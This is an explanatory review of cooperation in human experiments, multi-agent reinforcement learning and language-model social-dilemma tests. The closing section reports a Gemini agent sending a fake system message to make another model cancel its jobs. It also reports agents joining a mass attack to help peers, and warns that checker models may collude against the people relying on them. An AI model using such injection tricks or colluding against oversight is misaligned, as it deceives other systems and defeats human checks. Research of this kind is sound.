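Players' expectations about each other predicted cooperation much better than any payoff did. In the larger experiment, someone certain that the other player would cooperate was about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than someone certain that the other player would defect. Moderate altruism would predict the reverse in the three of the eight games where temptation is larger than the loss from being exploited.

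Reciprocity or a dislike of unequal payoffs would explain the pattern better. But the pattern may also arise because people who have already decided to cooperate assume that others will do the same. Gächter and colleagues point to experiments that avoid this problem by changing people's beliefs or by asking what they would do for each possible choice by the others. These experiments also suggest that many people cooperate conditionally.

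Blanco and colleagues (2011) directly tested whether generous people cooperate more by measuring generosity and cooperation in the same people, according to *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014). People who gave more in a dictator game didn't contribute more to a shared fund in a single round, but they were more likely to cooperate as the second mover in a Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing the first mover cooperate. One possible reason is that a second mover doesn't have to guess what the other player will do, so his concern for others affects his choice more directly.

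Hashidate cites research by Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) showing that a person's preferences about how to divide money are stable across games and over time. Changing attitudes therefore probably don't explain the weak link between these preferences and contributions. Stable preferences can still predict cooperation poorly if cooperation also depends on expectations.

### Who cooperates when the game is repeated?

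Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so a pairing lasted eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the other player gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and players couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

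When cooperating gave the other player only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, cooperative equilibria existed, and people cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used in the last four pairings, when they had some experience. The table shows what some of these strategies would earn, in points per pairing, against the estimated mix of opponents. The payoffs for each strategy come from Dreber and colleagues, and the last column weights them by how common each strategy was. Two people who always tried to defect would still earn a little, because they would sometimes cooperate by mistake.

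| Benefit to the other player | If everyone always defected | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit for tat | Tit for two tats | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 6 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 27.1 |

Cooperation made nearly everyone better off than in a group where everyone always defects, even in the first row, where defectors gained the most. Only two strategies did worse there: always cooperating, which would have lost 1.25 points but nobody seemed to use, and waiting for three defections before retaliating, which about 1% used. In the last two rows, the cooperative strategies in the table also earned more than constant defection.

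After the repeated games, Dreber and colleagues had players take part in a dictator game, in which each divided $6 with a stranger who would take part in a later study. They had results for 240 of the 278 people in the main sessions. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

When cooperating wasn't an equilibrium, people who gave something had cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than people who gave nothing. In the other sessions, the difference was about 4 points and not statistically significant, and selfish players were, if anything, less likely to defect every time. The contrast is suggestive but not firm, because the two effects differed significantly only after Dreber and colleagues controlled for age, gender and other characteristics.

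An altruism weight of 0.22 fitted the choices in the low-benefit sessions fairly well. In a single round with those payoffs, a player would need a weight of 2/3 to cooperate. Players must therefore have cooperated in large part because they expected cooperation in return, and in part out of concern for their partner. With a benefit of 8, the 0.22 weight predicted far too much unconditional cooperation.

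Dreber and colleagues also tried the Fehr-Schmidt model, in which people dislike inequality, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.6$, but it fitted no better. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, such players would do best to defect first and then play tit for tat, but at most 5% of people did this. The model also penalised patient strategies heavily because their users sometimes fall behind a defector, yet these strategies were common and profitable.

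The players' own explanations also point to self-interest. In every type of session, at least three-quarters of players rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other person as a reason for cooperating. People may not know or admit their real motives, but because they usually want to look generous, they would be more likely to overstate their altruism than their self-interest.

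Another way to separate the motives is to tell people when they have reached the last round. Someone who cooperates only for future rewards should then stop, while someone who wants to return a kindness should continue. According to Dreber and colleagues, Cabral and colleagues (2010) and Reuben and Suetens (2012) varied whether players knew they were in the last round, and both teams concluded that most people were selfish.

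### What people expect of each other

Even if most cooperation in repeated games is self-interested, that doesn't explain why people facing the same payoffs behave so differently. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked players which strategies they thought others were using. Their answers strongly predicted whether they cooperated, and most players chose strategies that would do well if those beliefs were right. The beliefs became more accurate with experience.

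*Beliefs in Repeated Games* describes a similar experiment, in which people with different strategies also had different beliefs. Players tended to underestimate how many others used less cooperative strategies. When the number of rounds was fixed, this optimism helped explain why cooperation broke down slowly.

Pessimism about others can lower a player's own payoff. With a benefit of 8, the 23% of people who always defected earned 21 points per pairing, compared with almost 30 for tit for two tats. Dreber and colleagues suggest that these players didn't learn their mistake because they rarely saw how others would respond to sustained cooperation. Someone who expects everyone to defect has no reason to try it. A selfish person with more accurate beliefs would have cooperated, raising both his own payoff and his partners'.

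### How patient are conditional cooperators?

Conditional cooperators can protect themselves by withdrawing cooperation, but when players make mistakes, retaliating quickly lowers their payoffs. With a benefit of 8, grim trigger earned almost 6 points less per pairing than tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row.

In the sessions with that benefit, players were more patient when the computer sometimes reversed their choices. Just after a partner's first defection, 42% kept cooperating when there were no errors, compared with 77% when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen and 66% when it reversed one in eight. Many players said they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. How much players gave in a dictator game didn't predict this patience, so it probably had more to do with strategy than with kindness.

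In the theory of generous tit for tat, players forgive each defection with some probability. Most of the patient players instead seemed to wait for a second or third defection before retaliating. Others could exploit them by alternating between defection and cooperation, although few people appear to have tried. Fudenberg and colleagues found nobody using Pavlov, even in the sessions where it was an equilibrium.

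*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. The replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

### Shared funds and the slow decline of giving

Withdrawing cooperation works less well in a group, because it hurts other contributors as well as the free rider. Suppose ten people each have 20 units every round, and a shared fund multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally. Three never contribute. The other seven contribute everything in the first round, then match the group's average from the previous round.

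In the first round the average contribution is 14, and everyone receives 22.4 from the fund. Each contributor put in 20 and so gains 2.4, while each free rider gains 22.4. Contributions then shrink by 30% each round, to less than 1 unit per contributor by the tenth, so everyone still gains in every round but the gains almost disappear. If four people never contributed, the contributors would lose from the start, because each would put in 20 and get back only 19.2.

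Another possible reason for such a decline, besides disappointment with free riders, is that some people start out generous and become more selfish as they think about the game. The participants who played all eight of Gächter and colleagues' games tended to cooperate less as they went on, although they had learned nothing about what others had done. A small study of children by Harbaugh and Krause (2000) also fits this explanation. According to Dreber and colleagues, children who gave more in a dictator game contributed more to a shared fund in the first round but not in the last.

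Conditional kindness can also extend to people who had no part in the original favour. In *Pay It Forward*, Chuan and Zhang (2024) let people give to strangers, in some cases after receiving a gift from someone else. Because the new gift went to a third person, repaying the benefactor can't have been the motive. Both altruism and gratitude increased giving, while a dislike of inequality reduced it.

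### Does punishment pay for itself?

Punishment can target a free rider without hurting the contributors. Hwang and Bowles cite experiments, including work by Fehr and Gächter (2000), in which the prospect of punishment leads people to contribute more, sometimes close to the amount that is best for the group. But high contributions don't guarantee high earnings, because punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the target.

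People punish even when they can't gain from it. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues (2005), which Hwang and Bowles describe, participants played only once and paid 1 unit for each unit they took from someone else. Punishing a defector couldn't teach him to treat them better or even reduce his lead over them, yet 60% of cooperators did it. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) used repeated rounds but kept all punishments secret until the end, and people still punished low contributors. Both results suggest that anger or a desire for retribution can motivate punishment even when it isn't an investment in future cooperation.

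At the price Falk and colleagues set, each unit of punishment lowers the group's total by 2. In a fund that multiplies contributions by 1.6, each extra unit contributed raises the total by 0.6, so one unit of punishment cancels the gain from about 3.3 extra units. If people believe the threat of punishment, it can raise everyone's earnings at almost no cost, because nobody has to carry it out. But if people must keep punishing to maintain contributions, they may all end up with less than if they had contributed nothing.

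## What happens when AI agents are given concern for one another?

Experimenters can choose how much an artificial agent's training rewards it for helping others, whereas they can only estimate how much a person cares about a stranger. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually takes more of those that raise a number called its reward. If the designers add other agents' rewards to that number, the agent can learn to make concessions. "Concern" here means only that the others' rewards affect what the agent learns to do.

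Language models such as ChatGPT learn mainly from text, and nobody sets an altruism weight for them. Researchers can tell them what to aim for, or watch how they treat each other without such instructions.

### Adding other agents' rewards

Most of the experiments use two simulated worlds in which agents earn a point for each apple they eat. In Clean Up, apples stop growing when a river gets too dirty, and an agent earns nothing for leaving the orchard to clean the river. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents that learn only from their own rewards tend to neglect the river and strip the patches.

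Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) trained agents on a weighted sum of their own and others' rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports that Peysakhovich and Lerer proved this makes agents more likely to reach the good equilibrium in Stag Hunt games. Cooperation is already an equilibrium in these games, so concern for others only had to change which equilibrium the agents learned.

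Hughes and colleagues (2018) instead built on Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which players dislike being ahead or behind. Two equally successful agents rarely eat an apple at the same moment, so comparing their rewards moment by moment would make them look unequal. Each agent therefore compares running totals,

$$e_i^t = d\,e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t ,$$

where $r_i^t$ is agent $i$'s reward at time $t$, and $d$, a number between 0 and 1, makes older rewards count for less. The agent loses reward in proportion to how far its total is above or below the others'. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, explain that the two penalties have different effects. An agent that loses reward for being ahead has a reason to share the cleaning, while one that loses reward for being behind has a reason to punish whoever is ahead. In some versions of these games it can do so with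 a beam that costs the shooter 1 point and the target 50.

### How much of its own reward can an agent keep?

In a matrix game, the self-interest level can be calculated directly from the payoffs. Clean Up has too many strategies for that, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training groups of agents. They trained one agent alone and then added others, up to seven, with each agent learning only from its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four left enough apples for the patches to regrow, but larger groups stripped them. An agent that eats an apple gets the whole benefit but bears a smaller share of the future loss as the group grows.

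Willis and colleagues then made the agents share rewards, lowering the share that each one kept step by step. The agents began with selfish habits, so they had to learn their way out of a bad outcome. The estimated self-interest level is the largest share at which the group's total is not significantly below the best total at any share. These are the average totals near the threshold for groups of seven, with the equivalent altruism weights:

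| Share each agent keeps | Altruism weight a | Commons Harvest, total | Clean Up, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2 | 208 | – |
| 33% | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 18% | 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubles between weights of 0.33 and 0.4, which puts the self-interest level at 29%. In Clean Up, the total rises more gradually, and the estimated level of 25% depends on the significance cutoff of 0.1 that Willis and colleagues used. The difference between the totals at 29% and 25% had a p-value of 0.06, so with the more common cutoff of 0.05, the level would be 29% in both games. Each average comes from only five training runs.

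The totals don't show how individual agents fared, but sharing rewards guarantees each agent part of what the others collect. In a recording of Clean Up after training, one agent had become a full-time cleaner that ate no apples. Without transfers, such an agent would end up with nothing, but if every agent keeps 25% of its rewards, it receives an eighth of what the others collect. At a total of 4,613, that would be 577 points, not far below an equal share of 659.

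Willis and colleagues compared cooperative and selfish agents directly by freezing their learned behaviour and mixing them in one group, without transfers. In Commons Harvest, each extra cooperator raised the group's total payoff, but an agent earned more by behaving selfishly no matter how many others cooperated.

Agents that share rewards can still end up with a low total. In Commons Harvest, even the best groups of seven collected less in total than one agent did alone. With equal sharing, all seven would have gained if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

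Sharing rewards also brought no gain in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 split among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so eating green ones pays off in the long run even for a selfish agent. The obstacle was learning this. Agents that started out in a full group ate almost nothing but red ones, because the return from green ones came too late for them to connect it with their own actions. Agents that had first learned alone and in smaller groups did eat green ones, and sharing rewards then added nothing.

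### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents to maximise

$$u=\big(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $R$ is an agent's future reward. At $\rho=1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. At lower values of $\rho$, a gain for the agent with less counts for more.

After trying several settings for Clean Up, they chose $\alpha=0.3$ and $\rho=0.2$. When both agents have equal rewards, each puts 2.3 times as much weight on the other's reward as on its own, which is well beyond partial altruism. This relative weight falls as the other agent gets ahead, reaching 1 when the other has about 2.9 times as much reward.

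Wei and colleagues report each pair's total and an index of equality. With only two agents, these averages are enough to estimate what each one earned in an episode of 1,000 steps:

| What the agents maximise | Clean Up: poorer agent | Clean Up: richer agent | Harvest: poorer agent | Harvest: richer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 20 | 100 | 243 | 247 |
| Sum of both rewards | 5 | 175 | 255 | 325 |
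| Own reward, with a dislike of inequality | 42 | 98 | 200 | 230 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 119 | 191 | 346 | 374 |

In Clean Up, maximising the plain sum of the agents' rewards raised the total from 120 to 180, but the poorer agent earned less than the poorer agent in a selfish pair. One agent did all the cleaning while the other ate nearly all the apples. When altruism was combined with fairness, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, and even the poorer one earned more than the richer agent in a selfish pair. The combination also raised both agents' earnings in Harvest, a close relative of Commons Harvest, although Wei and colleagues ran each method there with only one random seed. Harvest agents that disliked inequality but lacked altruism both did worse than selfish agents.

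Xu and colleagues tested their logarithmic version of altruism, which also favours whoever has least, on seven agents in Clean Up. Fully altruistic agents with this objective collected about 120 apples per episode and divided them fairly evenly. Agents that maximised the plain sum collected about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest.

Full altruism wasn't the best setting even with the logarithms. With one learning algorithm, a weight of 0.7 gave the largest harvest and a weight of 1 the smallest. With a less stable algorithm, a weight of 0.5 did best. This is probably because a fully altruistic agent's reward rises whenever anyone eats an apple, usually for reasons unrelated to what the agent has just done, so it learns little about which of its own actions helped. In Milchtaich's theory, payoffs at a stable equilibrium keep rising up to a weight of 1, so this difficulty in learning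 is a separate reason to keep the weight below 1. Xu and colleagues don't describe a purely selfish group, so their results compare degrees of altruism but don't show that any of them beats selfishness.

### Almost the same harvest, divided very differently

Agents outside a simulation usually can't see each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent learn to predict its own reward and then estimate what it would have earned in another agent's position. They compared agents that used these estimates with agents that saw the others' actual rewards and with selfish agents. Groups had five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest. Each figure averages eight training runs with the settings that produced the highest and most reliable totals in earlier trials.

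| Type of agent | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Values others' average outcome, sees rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Values own and others' outcomes, sees rewards | 1,405 | 5.3 | 744 | 3.2 |
| Dislikes inequality, sees rewards | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Values others' average outcome, estimates rewards | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
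| Dislikes inequality, estimates rewards | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Clean Up, groups using two of the methods collected almost the same number of apples, 1,405 and 1,353, more than five times the total for a selfish group. In the first group, the poorest agent got 5.3 apples, no more than the poorest agent in a selfish group. In the second, the poorest agent got 251.5, more than all five selfish agents collected together, so every agent gained.

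The difference comes from who cleaned. The two poorest agents did 86% of the cleaning in the group that collected 1,405 apples and 51% in the group that collected 1,353. An equal division would have given them 40%.

A designer who compares methods only by their totals will tend to pick one that exploits an agent. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings for five agents in Clean Up. They arrived at the method with 1,405 apples when they chose by the total, and at the one with 1,353 when they chose by Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls towards zero if any agent gets almost nothing.

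Agents did better with estimated rewards than with actual ones. An agent that dislikes inequality and sees actual rewards compares what each agent has already earned. After eating an apple, it seems far ahead of an agent that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. If the penalty for being ahead is strong, agents stop eating altogether. The more successful agents also estimated what each of the others was about to earn, which removed most of this apparent gap and doubled the harvest. The agents that saw actual rewards didn't estimate future earnings, so the comparison doesn't show that it is better not to see rewards.

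Looking ahead can also fail badly. The same inequality-averse agents collected no apples in Clean Up when they had no memory and each saw only the area around itself, because they were reacting to inequalities that didn't exist.

In Commons Harvest, the poorest agent did worse under every kind of concern in the table than in a selfish group. When agents valued the others' average outcome and saw the others' rewards, one agent ate about 560 of the 657 apples. Agents that disliked inequality and saw each other's rewards nearly stopped harvesting or fired beams at one another, although the results varied greatly between runs. The poorest agent did best, with 31.2 apples, in a control group whose agents ignored each other and learned from a rescaled version of their own reward.

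A simpler game, Escape Room, shows why a higher total payoff may have to be split unevenly. Three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish agents don't pull, and everyone gets about 0. Once two agents are pulling, a third who joins them loses 1 but brings the rest of the group 20, so an altruism weight of 0.05 is enough to keep all three pulling. Groups that learned to do this earned a total of 17 per episode, but the same three agents always lost 1 each.

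Mohamed and colleagues then gave agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes and reduced the reward of the agents who had been ahead. With the most successful version for five agents, the total fell to 13.1, but the poorest agent gained 1.3 on average, so everyone did better than in a selfish group. Perfect turn-taking would have given each agent 3.4. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was, and exactly three of them pulled at the first step only 18% of the time, as often as if they had chosen independently.

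In separate studies, Mohamed, Wei and Xu and their colleagues gave all the agents in a group the same kind of preference, so their results don't show how a concerned agent would fare among selfish ones.

### Language models that look after themselves

Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested language models in social dilemmas. Both groups found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, cooperated less and tended to free-ride on others' contributions.

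In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that defection is no longer limited to reasoning models. They tested six models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game, and told each model to maximise its own points. Five of the six almost always defected when they played once. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, defected both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that newer models may defect without reasoning because their training data includes other models' written reasoning. The instruction to maximise points may hide differences that would appear under a more neutral prompt.

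They then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see how each new partner has behaved. In one version they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so.
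- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that a player scores 0, the selfish baseline, if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. They also simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

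| Arrangement | Average score | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.32 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

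GPT-4o scored −0.13. It cooperated, and the other five models earned more than 0 partly at its expense. With repetition, mediation or contracts, each of the six models earned more on average than it did without them, and more than if everyone had defected. But the gains weren't equal. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts can move points between players.

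None of this required concern for others. The models most often explained their choices by their own payoff and by what would be stable in equilibrium. For the same reason, selection removed the cooperators when there was no arrangement, but when there was one it removed the models that failed to identify when cooperation would raise their own payoff.

Reputation worked worst. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with the fuller record, it can sustain cooperation among players who are likely enough to keep playing, but giving the models that record made results slightly worse. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet.

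### Contributing whatever the risk

Other language models have looked far more generous, but in one experiment how much they gave depended little on what their giving achieved. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and had them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, there was a known probability that all of them would lose whatever they had left. The table gives each player's average payoff if nobody contributes and if everyone contributes an equal share of 20.

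| Risk of losing everything if the pool falls short | Nobody contributes | Everyone contributes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 |

Four of the five models tested contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero when they played with copies of themselves. At a risk of 90%, contributing an equal share leaves every player 16 units better off than if nobody had contributed, but at a risk of 10% it leaves them 16 units worse off. At high risk, selfish players could also reach the better outcome because everyone contributing 20 units is an equilibrium, but so is everyone contributing nothing.

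Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero. Altruism can't explain this, because no other player gains from the units a contributor gives up. The original instructions, which said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split, may have played a part. More neutral wording made no difference, but most models contributed less at zero risk when Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own payoff mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. Several models could identify which choice had the higher average payoff at a given risk, yet hardly changed their contributions.

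Habits like these are fragile in mixed groups. Suppose everyone is on course to contribute exactly 20, the risk is 90%, and one player skips the last contribution of 2. The pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target. The five who paid in full now average 2 units instead of 20. The player who held back averages 2.2, which is slightly more than the others but far less than the 20 it would have kept by paying. Huynh and colleagues report that a single agent's shortfall in the last round often caused groups to miss the target, while groups that had paid more than necessary could still reach it.

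Within a group, whoever contributes less earns more on average, unless everyone is certain to lose everything if the group misses its target. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copied those earning more. In a population of six, all in one group, the agents came to favour the model that contributed least, and the group reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, a model that contributed exactly its share spread instead when the risk of losing everything was moderate or high. A likely reason is that agents could also copy members of other groups that had reached the target.

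Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar lack of adjustment in the Qwen 2.5 models. People who play ten rounds of a public goods game usually contribute less over time, but these models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models didn't defect in the last round even when the instructions pointed it out. Versions trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than versions without that training. Teo compared the models' choices with people's but didn't test whether the models earned more than selfish players would.

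### Regard for another model's welfare

Language models increasingly manage, assist and experiment on other models. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for signs of welfare regard in seven such situations. They define welfare regard as considering how one's actions might benefit or harm another for its own sake. For example, one model could comfort an assistant that had received abusive comments, or give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another could finish its work. The researchers neither trained the models to show welfare regard nor told them to.

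Claude Opus 4.8's behavior fit this definition 38% of the time, averaged across the seven situations, and four other models' behavior fit it between 27% and 32% of the time. These percentages aren't altruism weights, because they count a kind word as well as a real sacrifice. Claude was more generous with comfort than with resources, while GPT-5.5 was more generous with resources. The models may also have had other reasons to help, such as a general habit of helpfulness or an assumption that they shared a goal.

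When Claude was monitoring conversations between other agents and saw one abusing another, it always stepped in if this left fewer than three other conversations unchecked. It stepped in less often as that number grew, roughly as an altruist would. Claude also responded to labels. In a test where it could share resources with a second agent, it did so 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but only 15% of the time when the agent was Claude labelled as GPT-5.5. Such labels are easy to fake, so helping only one's own kind would give little protection against exploitation.

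Cassel and colleagues didn't measure whether both agents ended up better off than two selfish agents would have. In most of the situations they tested, the help went one way, so the helper had little or nothing to gain. Some agents also tried to exploit the helper. When one model wouldn't give up its place in the queue, a Gemini agent sent it a fake system message telling it to cancel its own jobs. The models generally recognised such tricks.

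Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the group, as the two firms' concessions harmed their buyers. Some safety methods use one model to check another's work, and these methods fail if the two models cooperate against the people relying on the check. Cassel and colleagues point to an attack involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had joined in because they were generally inclined to help their peers, and that some had sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. It is unclear whether they acted out of concern for one another, because agents that regarded the whole group as a single self might have done the same.
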